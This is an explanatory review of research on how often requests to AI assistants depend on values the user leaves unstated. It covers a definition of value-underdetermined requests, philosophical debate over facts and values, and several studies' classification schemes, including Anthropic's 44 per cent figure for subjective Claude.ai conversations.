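# How often do requests to AI assistants depend on unstated values rather than facts?

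## What does it mean for an answer to depend on values the user has not stated?

Some requests to AI assistants have an answer that holds for anyone who asks. For others, a good answer depends on what the user cares about, which users often don't say. Researchers' estimates of how common the second kind is range from under one per cent to about three quarters, partly because the studies count different things. The estimates are therefore hard to interpret without a careful definition.

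"What's the capital of France?" has the same answer for everyone, but "Should I change careers?" does not. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025), a study of conversations with Claude, used a language model to sort the conversations, and its instructions to the model gave these two questions as examples at opposite ends of a scale from purely objective to purely subjective. "Is coffee good for you?" is harder to place on that scale. *Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024) uses it to illustrate a question that leaves out something the answer depends on. A reply about antioxidants and mental alertness may be fine for many people, but it would be unacceptable for someone with certain health conditions.

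### A test for missing values

A request is value-underdetermined when the best answer depends on the person's values and the request does not say which values apply. The best answer would change if the person cared about different things, even if all the facts about the world and the person's circumstances stayed the same.

Career advice is a clear example. Huang and colleagues open with a student who asks an assistant for career advice, where the reply has to weigh financial security, personal fulfilment and family expectations against one another. Two people with the same job, savings and prospects in a new field could agree on every forecast, including the odds of finding work and the likely drop in salary. One should still stay and the other should go, because one cares most about security and the other about doing work that seems worthwhile. A factual question, such as what the capital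 of France is, has the same answer whatever the user values.

Answering the coffee question requires facts about the user and, for some people, knowing their values as well. Malaviya and colleagues imagine the assistant asking a follow-up question, "Do you have hypertension?", which has a factual answer. But suppose the assistant already knows the facts, including that coffee makes this user more alert at work and makes them sleep less. Whether that trade is a good one still depends on how much they mind being tired in the evening, and someone with the same body and the same job might mind much less.

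In symbols, write *a*(*r*, *F*, *V*) for the best answer to request *r*, given facts *F* and values *V*. Then *r* is value-underdetermined if there are two sets of values, *V*₁ and *V*₂, that people who send *r* might really hold, such that

*a*(*r*, *F*, *V*₁) ≠ *a*(*r*, *F*, *V*₂),

and *r* does not settle which of the two applies. The words "might really hold" matter. Without them a critic could invent a user who prizes being lied to, and even the capital of France would pass the test. It also matters that *F* leaves out what the person values. Someone's values are facts too, facts of psychology, and if *F* contained them there would be nothing left to vary.

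The last condition, that the request does not settle the matter, is a matter of degree. Huang and colleagues give the example of a user choosing between a nice resort and a modest campground for a family reunion, who says that everyone should come and that the reunion should strengthen family bonds. They would record "family bonds" as a value the user stated, but would not record a concern for including poorer relatives, even though the user had alluded to the costs. Wanting a close family helps guide the choice, but it does not settle how much the user may ask a cousin who is short of money to spend.

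A request can depend on unstated values even when an assistant could give everyone the same conditional answer, such as "if security matters most to you, stay; if not, consider leaving." That is often a sensible reply when the assistant doesn't know the person's priorities. If it did know them, a shorter and more definite answer would usually be better, and that answer would vary with the person's values. The definition covers only what a request leaves out, not how an assistant should respond to the omission.

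### Missing facts, unclear words and tastes

A request is underspecified if it leaves out something the answer depends on. That could be a value, but it could also be a fact, an intended meaning or a taste.

The answer to "Do I need a visa for Japan?" depends on a fact the user hasn't stated, their citizenship. Two travellers with the same passport and the same plans get the same answer whatever they care about. Huang and colleagues list this question alongside the capital of France, in a category they describe as one where the same answer would be valid for any user. That isn't strictly true of the visa question, but they sort questions by how much judgment the assistant has to exercise, and looking up a visa rule for a given nationality takes very little judgment.

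"What is a transformer?" poses a different problem because the word has more than one meaning. It could mean a device that changes the voltage of an electric current, or the neural network design behind today's language models. Once the user says which they mean, the assistant can answer without knowing their values.

Taste is the hardest of these to separate from values, because it behaves in much the same way under the test. With "What book should I read next?", another example from Malaviya and colleagues, the best answer can differ between two readers in identical circumstances because they enjoy different things. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson holds that an authentic value judgment must be one the person could endorse on reflection, a view Hilary Putnam (2002) quotes with approval in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy and Other Essays*. Many actual wants and moods fail that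 standard. A liking for detective stories needs no such endorsement, but somebody who turns down a better-paid job to stay near ageing parents probably thinks the choice would stand up to scrutiny, and would be troubled to find that it didn't.

That line is workable but blurry, since a reader may want the next book to make them a better citizen. Not every researcher draws it, either. Huang and colleagues distinguish preferences from "deeper values" and note that discussions of software often depend on preferences. But their study counts as a value any normative consideration that appears to influence the assistant's reply to a subjective question, and the two assistant values they found most often were helpfulness and professionalism. A count that uses this broad definition will be higher than a count of considerations a user would defend on reflection, even if both use the same conversations.

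A single request can leave out facts, tastes and values. Malaviya and colleagues examined a request for a five-day holiday itinerary in Switzerland, starting from Basel. The follow-up questions they list include whether the user is travelling alone, which is a fact, whether the user prefers outdoor activities to historical sites, which is mostly taste, and whether the budget is economy, mid-range or luxury. The budget is partly a matter of fact, since a bank balance sets a limit, but it can also depend on values, since two people with the same balance may disagree about how much it is right to spend on a holiday.

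A request can have many good answers without depending on values. For example, the same user might be equally happy with several different replies to "Can you summarize recent work on mRNAs?" A request is open-ended if it allows several different and comparably good answers, for whatever reason. Requests for career advice are usually open-ended too, but they are value-underdetermined because the best answers differ between users who agree on the facts.

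### Where the evidence comes from

Nobody can run the test directly on a large scale, because that would require finding, for each of thousands of requests, pairs of people who agree on everything except their values. Researchers instead use three kinds of indirect evidence.

Conversation logs are records of what users and an assistant wrote to each other. Huang and colleagues started from a random sample of 700,000 Claude.ai conversations from one week in February 2025, and prompted language models to identify features of each one, such as the task and the values expressed. Logs are useful because they contain what people really ask, but they omit what the user left unsaid. A person or model reading a log therefore has to judge from the text alone whether a user with different priorities would have needed a different reply.

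Classifications of requests sort them by what is missing. Malaviya and colleagues took 3,580 queries from five datasets used to test language models, drew up a set of categories by hand, and had GPT-4o assign each query to one or more of them. A program that assigns items to categories is called a classifier, and the log studies depend on classifiers too. A category's prevalence is the share of a defined population that falls into it. Test sets may not resemble everyday traffic, so the choice of population matters as much as the choice of category.

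The third kind comes from annotators, people whom researchers pay or recruit to label requests or judge responses. Typically, an annotator reads a request and two responses and says which response is better. Malaviya and colleagues recruited annotators through Prolific, a website for finding research participants. They showed each example to three people, shuffled the order of the responses and allowed ties. They also gave the task to model judges, which are language models used as evaluators in place of people, and did not let any model judge its own responses. When three annotators disagree about two replies to the coffee question, their votes alone don't show whether they applied different values, pictured different users, such as a healthy adult and a patient with high blood pressure, or disagreed because one of them misread a reply.

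These votes matter beyond research because developers train assistants on them. A developer collects many comparisons, each consisting of a request, two responses and a choice. The developer then trains a second model, the reward model, to score responses so that the ones people chose tend to score higher than the ones they rejected. A standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, links the gap between two scores to the probability that a person prefers one response to the other. Finally, the developer trains the assistant to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. In the simplest version, the reward model receives only the request and the response, with no information about who judged them or what that person cared about. If annotators split over a career question because half of them prize security, the training data contain contradictory votes on the same pair, and the reward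 model still gives each response a single score for both groups.

### Do facts and values come apart?

The test depends on being able to change the values while keeping the facts fixed. Many philosophers think this is harder than it sounds, and some of their arguments apply directly to the coffee question.

Putnam rejects the idea that every judgment is either a statement of fact, which can be objectively true, or a value judgment, which can't. He traces this idea from David Hume's claim that no "ought" follows from an "is" to the logical positivists, philosophers of the 1920s and 1930s who wanted all meaningful language to resemble the language of physics. His first argument against them is that science itself depends on values. Scientists prefer theories that are coherent and simple, and they cannot independently check that this preference leads to the truth, because any check would use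 the same standards.

The second argument concerns words like "cruel", which a historian can use to describe a monarch and a parent can use to condemn a teacher. Defenders of a strict separation between facts and values have tried to split such words into a descriptive part, such as "causing deep suffering", and an attitude of disapproval. Putnam replies that the descriptive part doesn't pick out the right cases. Before anaesthesia, surgeons caused terrible pain but were not normally being cruel. Someone who corrupts a gifted young person to stop them from fulfilling a talent may be extremely cruel, even if the victim never feels any obvious pain. To apply the word properly, one must be able to adopt, at least in imagination, the point of view from which cruelty is bad. Philosophers call concepts of this kind "thick".

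Whether something is "good for you" also depends on a value judgment. In *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, Anna Alexandrova calls a hypothesis "mixed" when it makes an empirical claim about causes or correlations but defines at least one of its terms by a value judgment. Her main examples are claims about health and well-being. Psychologists, she writes, use three different conceptions of well-being: a favourable balance of positive over negative emotions, satisfaction with one's life overall, and good functioning, including competence and a sense of meaning. Coffee may not affect all three in the same way. So even if a user supplied every medical detail, answering the question would still require a choice about what counts as doing well.

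Uwe Peters (2020), in *Values in science*, thinks this is less troubling than it appears. Researchers can state a standard at the start and make their claim conditional on it (*if* well-being means life satisfaction, then coffee has a certain effect), so the research can go ahead without anyone having to endorse the standard. Alexandrova had already objected that this only moves the value judgment to an earlier stage, where someone must still pick the standard. Peters answers that scientists may pick one for innocent reasons, for instance because nobody has yet studied the problem under that definition. That seems a fair answer for a research programme, but a much weaker one for an assistant whose user wants to know about coffee and has no interest in filling gaps in the literature. The assistant can state its standard, and probably should, but it would still need the user's values to decide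 which standard to put first.

A different argument applies to questions with no thick words in them. Richard Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, starts from the premise that scientists accept and reject hypotheses. No evidence verifies a hypothesis completely, so accepting one means deciding that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it must be depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. In Rudner's example, anyone would demand more certainty that a drug does not contain a lethal quantity of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects.

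A line of decision theory makes the dependence exact. Let *p* be the probability that the hypothesis is true, *L*₁ the loss from accepting it if it is false, and *L*₂ the loss from rejecting it if it is true. Accepting has the lower expected loss when

*p* > *L*₁ / (*L*₁ + *L*₂).

If wrongly accepting a claim is as bad as wrongly rejecting it, any probability above 50 per cent is enough to accept it. If wrongly accepting it is 99 times worse, the probability must be above 99 per cent. Suppose two users ask whether a supplement is safe, and both would agree that the probability is 95 per cent. One dreads side effects, and the other dreads going without the benefit. A flat "yes" suits only the second user, so the right answer depends on values they have not stated, even though the question looked purely factual.

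An assistant that reports only the 95 per cent still makes a value judgment, if Rudner's argument about scientists applies to it. He argued that announcing a probability means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is that much. Heather Douglas's *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) extends the argument to the steps before any conclusion. She finds inductive risk, the chance of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis, in the choice of method and the recording of data as well. Her best example concerns slides of liver tissue from rats given dioxin, a toxic pollutant, in a study completed in 1978. As she recounts in a later chapter, *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, three other groups re-examined the slides over the next fourteen years and reached different conclusions about how much cancer there was. Calling a doubtful slide cancerous risks needless regulation,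 and calling it healthy risks leaving people exposed to a carcinogen, so the raw data already reflected how someone had handled those risks.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* describes two well-known objections to this view. Richard Jeffrey held that scientists doing basic research should not accept hypotheses at all, only assess how probable they are. Isaac Levi held that a profession's shared standards, such as rejecting a hypothesis at the 5 per cent significance level, leave the individual scientist no room for ethical judgment. Jeffrey's advice is of some practical use to an assistant whether or not Rudner's regress argument succeeds, because a user who is told "about 95 per cent" can at least do the remaining weighing alone. Levi's reply helps less, because a developer who fixed one threshold for every answer would make the answers uniform but would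 still be choosing for everyone how much risk is too much.

### A distinction of degree

These criticisms don't make the category useless, and the critics leave room for it. Putnam attacks a dichotomy that is supposed to cover every possible judgment, but he says that a modest distinction between ethical judgments and other judgments remains useful in some contexts. He writes that with ordinary distinctions "we are not surprised if they do not always apply." Douglas insists that evidence and values are different things even though they mix in practice. She also allows that values play little or no part in some cases, for example where scientists would have to strain their imaginations to find any uncertainty. The capital of France is such a case, because the probability that it is Paris is high enough to meet any reasonable standard.

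The test is whether differences in values *between users* would change the answer, so it doesn't require facts that are free of values. If an answer depends only on values that everyone who asks shares, the request is value-laden but not value-underdetermined. For example, "Was it cruel to torture prisoners for amusement?" uses a thick word, but the answer is the same for practically every user. Similarly, simplicity and coherence shape every explanation of photosynthesis, but few people who ask for one would want it to lack them. Alexandrova proposes a similar rule for mixed claims, which is to "check if value presuppositions are invariant to disagreements."

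On this reading, the test gives a degree of dependence on values. The best answer may barely change across the values that people who send a request actually hold, or it may reverse for a few of them or differ for nearly everyone. Researchers can roughly estimate this degree with a classifier or annotators, just as they measure poverty and other things without sharp boundaries.

A fairly serious drawback is that any single percentage now depends on a cut-off for how much an answer must change to count, and Rudner's argument applies to the choice of cut-off as well. A developer who worries about assistants imposing their values on people will want to catch every doubtful case, while one who worries about assistants hedging everything will not.

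The figure also then depends on the population being studied. "Should I become a vegetarian?" is a clear example of a value question, but in a community where everybody already believes that eating animals is wrong, it has one answer, health permitting. The same wording could therefore count as value-underdetermined in one country's traffic but not in another's. Disputes like the one over the rat livers are hard to classify on any reading, because people disagree about the facts partly because they weigh the possible errors differently, so we can't change how they weigh the errors while holding their view of the facts fixed.

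Finally, the measure does not count values that all users share. If an assistant's replies rest on an assumption that none of its users would question, the request counts as factual, even if the assumption is a bad one. A low prevalence would therefore mean only that users seldom differ in ways that would change the answer, not that assistants make few value judgments.

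## What can be missing from a request, and how often is it values?

Researchers usually classify what requests leave out to learn why an assistant failed at a task, so their categories describe what the assistant needed to finish it. *LHAW* (2026), a study of agents (assistants that carry out long tasks on their own), is typical. It examined which omissions made agents fail or diverge on 33 tasks, and identified four kinds of missing information: the goal, the constraints, the input and the context. It has no separate category for unstated values, which would probably count as missing constraints.

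Agents react differently to a missing goal than to a missing constraint. In *AM-Bench* (2026), leaving out the goal or making it vague cut the share of tasks that agents completed by 57.2 percentage points. Leaving out the constraints had almost no effect on completion, but every completed run failed the check against the original constraints. An unstated value is probably more like a missing constraint, because an assistant can easily answer a career question without knowing the user's values, and nothing in the answer shows that it would suit somebody else better.

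Unstated values are also hard to spot by reading requests. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) separates ambiguous requests from clear requests that leave out information the assistant needs, and points out that ambiguity is easier to notice because the competing readings are in the wording. "What is a transformer?" is ambiguous in this way, but "Should I change careers?" has only one reading, so its wording doesn't show that the answer depends on the user's values.

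### Five labels for benchmark queries

Malaviya and colleagues classify ordinary queries rather than agents' tasks, and one of their labels mentions values. Of their 3,580 queries, 2,500 come from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors ask two anonymous models a question and vote for the better reply. The rest come from AlpacaEval (645) and MT-Bench (57), two standard test sets for assistants; ExpertQA (300), a collection of experts' questions; and KIWI (78), a set of instructions for writing answers to research questions.

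| Label | Meaning | Example | Share of queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete | Lacks information essential to a response | What is the best team in the league? | 18.27% |
| Ambiguous | Has more than one possible reading | What is a transformer? | 1.87% |
| Subjective | The answer rests on opinions or personal values | Who is the greatest philosopher from the 20th century? | 18.69% |
| Open-ended | Allows several detailed responses | Can you summarize recent work on mRNAs? | 76.17% |
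| Closed-ended | Calls for a specific, concise answer | What is the capital of France? | 27.46% |

The shares add up to 142 per cent because GPT-4o could give a query more than one label. The open-ended and closed-ended shares alone add up to more than 100 per cent, so GPT-4o must have given both labels to at least 3.6 per cent of the queries, even though the two look like opposites. The one worked example in its instructions, "best team in the league", is labelled incomplete, subjective and closed-ended. It is presumably closed-ended because the answer is a single team once someone specifies the league and what "best" means.

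The 76 per cent figure is among the largest in this literature, but it has little to do with values. Under GPT-4o's instructions, a query is open-ended if it requires a detailed response and lacks a single, concise answer. "How do antibiotics work against bacteria?" meets this definition, although users with different values would all want the same mechanism explained.

The subjective label is more relevant. It covers about 670 queries, but it combines opinions with personal values, and the definition in GPT-4o's instructions is broader still, including any query where "personal beliefs and perspectives" can influence the response. Two people might disagree about the greatest philosopher because they value different things in philosophy, but also because they have read different books, or because only one of them thinks a famous argument is sound. The label also doesn't depend on what the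 user has already said, so a query that fully stated the user's values could still be subjective. Malaviya and colleagues had people check other parts of their work, but they don't describe a human check of these five labels.

Malaviya and colleagues also asked three models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, the looser question of whether it would help to know more about the user or the purpose of the query. All three answered yes for 1,881 queries, or 53 per cent, which the researchers then used in experiments on how context changes evaluators' verdicts. That is nearly three times the share of subjective queries, largely because the models' instructions also count wishes about length, format and citations as context. The researchers list eighteen common kinds of missing context, from the level of detail to the user's profession, and only two, cultural background and political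 views, come close to values.

### Open-ended queries in a public log

The proportion is similar in real conversations, which matters because benchmark queries might be unusual. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) built a dataset called Infinity-Chat from WildChat, a public log of about a million conversations with ChatGPT. They kept the 37,426 English, non-toxic queries to GPT-4 models that were between 15 and 200 characters long and came from conversations with a single exchange. GPT-4o then picked out greetings, gibberish and questions about the model itself, and classified each remaining query as closed-ended if it called for one answer or open-ended if it allowed several. It classified 26,070 queries as open-ended and 8,817 as closed-ended, so about 75 per cent of the classified queries were open-ended.

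The filters probably affect that figure. The 200-character limit excludes people who explain their circumstances at length, and keeping only single exchanges excludes those who explain them later. GPT-4o also rewrote unclear queries, so the dataset is a poor guide to how often a request's meaning is uncertain.

The researchers sorted the open-ended queries into six categories, four of which have subcategories. GPT-4o again labelled the queries and could give each one more than one label.

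| Category | Share of open-ended queries |
|---|---|
| Creative content generation | 58.0% |
| Brainstorming and ideation | 15.2% |
| Open-endedness | Analytical and interpretive 22.6%; speculative and hypothetical 22.2%; abstract conceptual 10.0%; philosophical 3.5%; ambiguous everyday 2.6% |
| Alternative perspectives | Controversial 2.5%; value-laden 2.3% |
| Alternative styles | Writing genres 38.5%; communication styles 3.2% |
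| Information-seeking | Concept explanations 23.6%; skill development 23.5%; problem solving 19.3%; recommendations 11.0%; personal advice 4.1%; decision support 2.2% |

More than half of these queries are requests for creative writing. One published example is a request for a sentence ending with the word "apple", where the user's values hardly matter.

*On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar, 2026) distinguishes whether a query leaves something out from how many valid answers it has, although "open-ended" is used for both. "Write a poem about AI" is well specified but has endless valid answers. "Which continent is the most diverse?" has only a few possible answers, but choosing between them requires deciding what "diverse" means. Questions about decisions are often like the one about continents. "Should I take the job?" has two possible answers, so a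 classifier that looks for a wide range of answers might miss it, though GPT-4o did classify a choice between new Zara and used Adidas trainers as open-ended.

The published examples in the value-laden category, at 2.3 per cent, are about contested subjects, so that figure doesn't measure how often requests depend on the user's own values. One user wanted strong arguments for why some people allow the death penalty, which an assistant can supply without knowing the user's own view. A much better example of a missing value appears under personal advice, where someone who plans to marry their girlfriend asks whether it is fair to help pay for the house she is buying.

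The same split appears in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), which codes conversations by their content. "Is Kanye a good role model?" is coded as value-laden because a reply has to take a position on contested values. "What should I do with my free time?" is coded as merely subjective, a category for requests that depend on personal preferences or on circumstances the user has left out. Unlike Malaviya and colleagues' label, this scheme partly separates values from taste. But a private choice between security and fulfilment could easily be coded as subjective, along with questions about hobbies.

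Infinity-Chat's labels for value-laden questions, controversial questions, personal advice and decision support add up to 11.1 per cent of the open-ended queries, or about 8 per cent of all the queries GPT-4o sorted as open or closed. The share of queries with at least one of these labels is lower if some queries have more than one. The share of value-underdetermined requests could still be higher than these figures, because some requests for recommendations or help with a problem also depend on values.

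Jiang and colleagues recruited 86 people to check the open-ended label on a sample of 100 queries, with three people judging each one. A majority agreed that the query was open-ended in 89 cases, and at least one person agreed in all 100. People differed more over how open the queries were. About 35 per cent of their answers put the number of reasonable alternatives above twenty, and 19 per cent put it below three. Since the sample came only from queries labelled open-ended, the check could show that GPT-4o had wrongly included some, but not that it had wrongly excluded others. GPT-4o's category labels are less reliable, since human annotators agreed with only 74.7 per cent of them. That is enough to establish that creative writing is common, but not to give much confidence in the figure for a category as small as 2.3 per cent.

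### Requests that lack something critical

A stricter approach counts only the omissions that get in the way of a good answer. In *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots*, Herlihy, Neville and colleagues (2024) drew 600 English queries of at least three words from OpenAssistant, a public collection of assistant conversations, and used GPT-4 to sort the queries into three groups. A query is critically underspecified if it lacks an important factor and is difficult to answer well without it. It has a minor omission if a high-quality answer is possible anyway, and it is sufficient if it includes all the important factors.

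More than 23 per cent of the queries fell into the critical group, though the paper's conclusion gives the figure as over 25 per cent. The published examples mostly lack facts. One user asks for parking near 72nd Street without naming the city, and another asks for good science channels on YouTube that they have "probably not heard of". A third doesn't know why a friend barely talks to them any more. Values might affect what this person should do about the friendship, but the first thing missing is the reason for the friend's silence.

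To test the classifier, Herlihy and colleagues generated artificial requests for films, gifts and plants, each with up to four requirements, and deleted some of them. They counted a request as critically underspecified if it had no more than one requirement left. GPT-4 found 28 of the 202 requests in this group (a recall of 0.139), including one of the 99 about films. Of the requests it labeled critically underspecified, about 58% were (a precision of 0.583).

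These scores are very poor, partly because of the rule behind them. Under that rule, someone who asks only for a comedy has left out something critical, yet most people could suggest a good one. GPT-4's low recall may therefore reflect reasonable judgements that differ from the rule as well as errors, and it is hard to say how either would carry over to real queries. The paper is also unclear about who did the labelling. The main text describes a GPT-4 classifier, while an appendix mentions OpenAssistant queries that the researchers labelled by hand. Herlihy and colleagues call human validation an important next step, and accept that reasonable annotators may disagree when they don't know what the user wanted. The 23 per cent figure is best taken as a rough indication that serious omissions are common, and it isn't broken down into facts, tastes and values.

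### Deleting information on purpose

Another way to study omissions is to delete something from a complete query and see how much worse the answer gets. Wen, Dong and colleagues did this in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) with deep research agents, which search for sources over many steps and write long reports.

Three junior researchers used an AI agent for two weeks, rewording their question and trying again whenever an answer disappointed them. Wen and colleagues compared the initial and final versions of these queries and found 176 pairs in which the final query contained something new. The initial query lacked scope, such as a period, place or population, in 45 per cent of these pairs, precise terminology in 37 per cent, and preferences in 33 per cent. Some queries lacked more than one of these. Because the percentages describe only the unsuccessful questions of three people,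 they are weak evidence of how often users in general leave these things out.

Wen and colleagues then used a language model to delete or blur each kind of information in queries from three research benchmarks, checked the results by hand, and gave both versions to three agents. A model judge scored every answer against the needs expressed in the complete query. If *q* is the complete query, *q*′ the shortened one, and *S*(*x*, *q*) the score of the answer to *x* judged by the needs in *q*, the effect of a deletion is the average of

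*S*(*q*′, *q*) − *S*(*q*, *q*).

In one case, the complete query was about using nebulised tranexamic acid, a drug that reduces bleeding, after a tonsillectomy. When the query left out the surgical setting, the agent wrote mostly about bleeding in the lungs, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42.

Removing preferences from queries generally lowered scores less than removing scope or making terminology vaguer. On the benchmark ResearchQA, the agent Tongyi-DR averaged 0.84 on complete queries, 0.76 without preferences, 0.68 without scope, 0.62 with vaguer terminology and 0.33 with all three changes. Across three agents and three benchmarks, the drop was statistically significant in seven of nine comparisons for scope, seven for terminology and four for preferences. Preferences may have reached significance less often partly because only 150 queries contained preferences to delete, compared with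 477 for scope and 409 for terminology, and real drops are harder to detect in smaller samples.

The experiment doesn't support the conclusion that assistants can do without knowing what users care about. "Preferences" here means criteria, comparisons and format. In one example, the deleted text asks for a detailed comparison of the strengths and weaknesses of some plugins for Obsidian, a note-taking program. More fundamentally, the experiment can only test the effect of deleting something the query contains. If the complete query never mentioned the user's values, they are missing from both versions, and the judge scores both answers by the same standard whoever the user is. The design would therefore show zero loss from an unstated value, even if that value mattered to the user.

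### One holiday under every scheme

These schemes differ widely in how they label the request for a five-day Swiss itinerary starting from Basel. Most of the labels below are what the published definitions seem to imply, because not all of the researchers classified this request.

| Scheme | Likely label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| *LHAW* | Missing constraint | The goal is clear but the budget is not |
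| Malaviya and colleagues | Open-ended, perhaps also subjective | Many itineraries would do, and personal views could influence the choice |
| Jiang and colleagues | Open-ended, under recommendations | They place a three-day plan for Osaka there |
| Kirsten and colleagues | Underspecified, with unlimited answers | Budget and interests are missing, and nobody could list every itinerary |
| *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* | Task-based, or subjective | The user wants a specific product, but its quality depends on preferences |
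| Herlihy and colleagues | Minor or critical omission | It depends on whether a good plan is possible without a budget |
| Wen and colleagues | Scope present, no preferences to delete | The user gives a place and a length but no criteria |

Suppose two travellers have the same money, companions and interests, but one thinks it wrong to add to the crowds in a small mountain village and the other sees no harm in it. Their best itineraries differ in a stop or two, so the request is slightly value-underdetermined. The labels in the table would stay the same if the travellers agreed about the village, or if they disagreed about something much larger, such as whether a holiday should be for rest or self-improvement.

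### The nearest label to missing values

Malaviya and colleagues' subjective label comes closest to measuring how often requests depend on unstated values. It is the only label in these schemes that mentions personal values, requires the answer to depend on them and applies to queries of every kind, whereas the value-laden labels mainly pick out contested subjects. The label covers 18.69 per cent of benchmark queries, but some of those depend on taste, some on differing opinions about the evidence, and some perhaps on values that the user did state. The true share could also be higher, because GPT-4o may not have counted requests for an itinerary or questions about whether a supplement is safe as subjective, and both can depend on unstated values. GPT-4o had no separate label for values, so the published shares cannot show how many of the about 670 subjective queries depend on them.

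## How did Anthropic find that 44 per cent of Claude conversations are subjective?

Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, reported in April 2025 that 44 per cent of a week's conversations on Claude.ai were subjective. The figure comes from an early step in *Values in the Wild*, a study by Huang and colleagues of the values Claude expresses in its replies. A request for a chemical formula reveals little about those values, so the researchers filtered out conversations in which value judgments were very unlikely to appear, and 44 per cent remained.

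A filter built for this purpose can let through some conversations without any values, because the later steps record "none" for them. This does more harm if somebody treats the share that remains after filtering as an estimate of how many conversations depend on the user's values.

### Four levels of judgment

The 700,000 sampled conversations took place on Claude.ai's Free and Pro plans between 18 and 25 February 2025, 91 per cent of them with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. To protect users' privacy, no person read these conversations. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model, classified each transcript, including Claude's replies, by whether the assistant was "required to make subjective judgments to complete the task/request". The instructions, which Huang and colleagues published in full, describe four levels of subjectivity.

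| Level | Description | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Purely objective | The answer is verifiable and the same for any user | Calculating compound interest; checking the syntax of a database query |
| 2. Mostly objective | Established knowledge, with some choice in how to present it | Debugging a function; explaining photosynthesis; creating a financial report |
| 3. Mostly subjective | Depends on individual circumstances, though expertise can guide the answer | Planning two weeks in Italy; designing a workout routine; choosing an application's architecture |
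| 4. Purely subjective | Depends entirely on personal preferences or values | Which programming language to learn first; which city would suit the user |

Anthropic instructed Haiku to check first whether definitive standards could verify the response. If they could, the conversation belonged at level 1 or 2, depending on whether presenting the information took any judgment. If they couldn't, it belonged at level 3 or 4, depending on whether established best practices could guide the reply. The filter kept only levels 3 and 4. It therefore removes a request to fix a bug, because the program either works afterwards or doesn't, but keeps a request to choose the program's architecture, because nobody can look up the right answer.

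Haiku classified each conversation as a whole, though one conversation may contain several requests. If a conversation changed character, Haiku was to go by its "predominant nature". It would probably label a long debugging session objective even if the user ended by asking whether to leave their job, a question that clearly depends on values.

Haiku could answer only "yes" (level 3 or 4) or "no". The prompt included an instruction to think first about how much judgment the task needs, but it also supplied the start of Haiku's answer, up to where the yes or no belongs. Haiku therefore could not write out any reasoning, which may have made its borderline decisions less reliable.

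The yes-or-no format also doesn't show which level applied to each conversation, so the 44 per cent can't be split by level. A count of level 4 conversations would have been useful here, because success at that level depends on "alignment with personal values", which is much closer to the definition of a value-underdetermined request than anything at level 3. That count would still include people choosing a first programming language, but it would leave out the workout routines and the databases.

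### Results in four samples

Huang and colleagues applied the filter to three more samples, which they needed for other parts of the study.

| Sample | Dates in 2025 | Conversations | Subjective | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main sample | 18–25 February | 700,000 | 308,210 | 44.0% |
| Second general sample | 27 February–6 March | 1.5 million | 641,900 | 42.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet only | 27 February–6 March | 700,000 | 301,753 | 43.1% |
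| Claude 3 Opus only | 27 February–6 March | 14,841 | 9,218 | 62.1% |

These figures have almost no sampling error, since the 95 per cent margin of error for a random sample of 700,000 is about a tenth of a percentage point. The three large samples are within 1.2 points of one another, so the share was fairly stable from one week to the next and between two versions of Sonnet. But a consistent mistake by Haiku would have shifted all three in the same direction, so their agreement doesn't show that the filter is accurate.

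The share of subjective conversations is much higher for Claude 3 Opus, most likely because people used it for different things. Opus was about a year old by then, and Anthropic had since released newer models. Among the subjective Opus conversations, the most common task was writing academic papers and other scholarly content (17.2 per cent), followed by creative writing (15.3 per cent). *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (2025), another analysis of Claude conversations, also found that people used Opus relatively more for creative and educational work, and 3.5 Sonnet relatively more for coding.

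Opus's replies could also have contributed to the difference, because Haiku was given the replies as well as the requests, and Opus's were more value-laden even on similar tasks. In creative writing, for example, Opus strongly supported the user's values in 58.7 per cent of conversations, compared with 40.2 per cent in the main sample. But Haiku was asked what the task required, and the 18-point difference in the share of subjective conversations seems too large to come mainly from how Opus replied.

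The 44 per cent figure describes one product's mix of users and tasks in one week, and that mix changes. The Decoder, a news site that covers AI, later reported that 55 per cent of paying Claude.ai users chose Opus for coding and 45 per cent chose it for educational tasks, so the newer Opus models no longer seem to be mainly for writers. The main sample covers only the Free and Pro plans of Claude.ai, so it leaves out businesses that reach Claude through their own software.

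Anthropic's follow-up study, published in July 2026, hasn't updated the figure. *Claude’s values across models and languages* analysed 309,815 subjective conversations, almost exactly as many as in 2025, but the similarity is a coincidence. Because the researchers chose to collect roughly 5,000 conversations for each combination of three models and twenty languages, the total doesn't show what share of traffic was subjective.

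### Checking the filter by hand

Nobody could read the sampled conversations, so six reviewers checked the filter on 90 others that users had submitted as feedback. According to the appendix to Huang and colleagues' paper, the filter correctly classified 97.8 per cent of these (88 conversations) as subjective or not, and gave 94.4 per cent (85) exactly the right level. Only two of its five mistakes would therefore have changed whether a conversation counted as subjective.

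The main text instead gives 94 per cent as the filter's accuracy in telling subjective conversations from objective ones, which the appendix puts at 97.8 per cent. The appendix is more detailed and probably right, so the main text probably understates the filter's accuracy slightly. It is also unclear how the reviewers obtained an exact level to check, because the published instructions allow only a yes or a no.

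This discrepancy is three conversations, which matters less than how the reviewers did the check. People who send feedback have often had an unusually good or bad experience, so their conversations may be easier or harder to classify than ordinary ones. Ninety conversations is also a small sample for judging a filter that sorted 700,000. The paper doesn't report whether each of the two mistakes was a subjective conversation labelled objective or the reverse, which anyone correcting the 44 per cent for errors would need to know.

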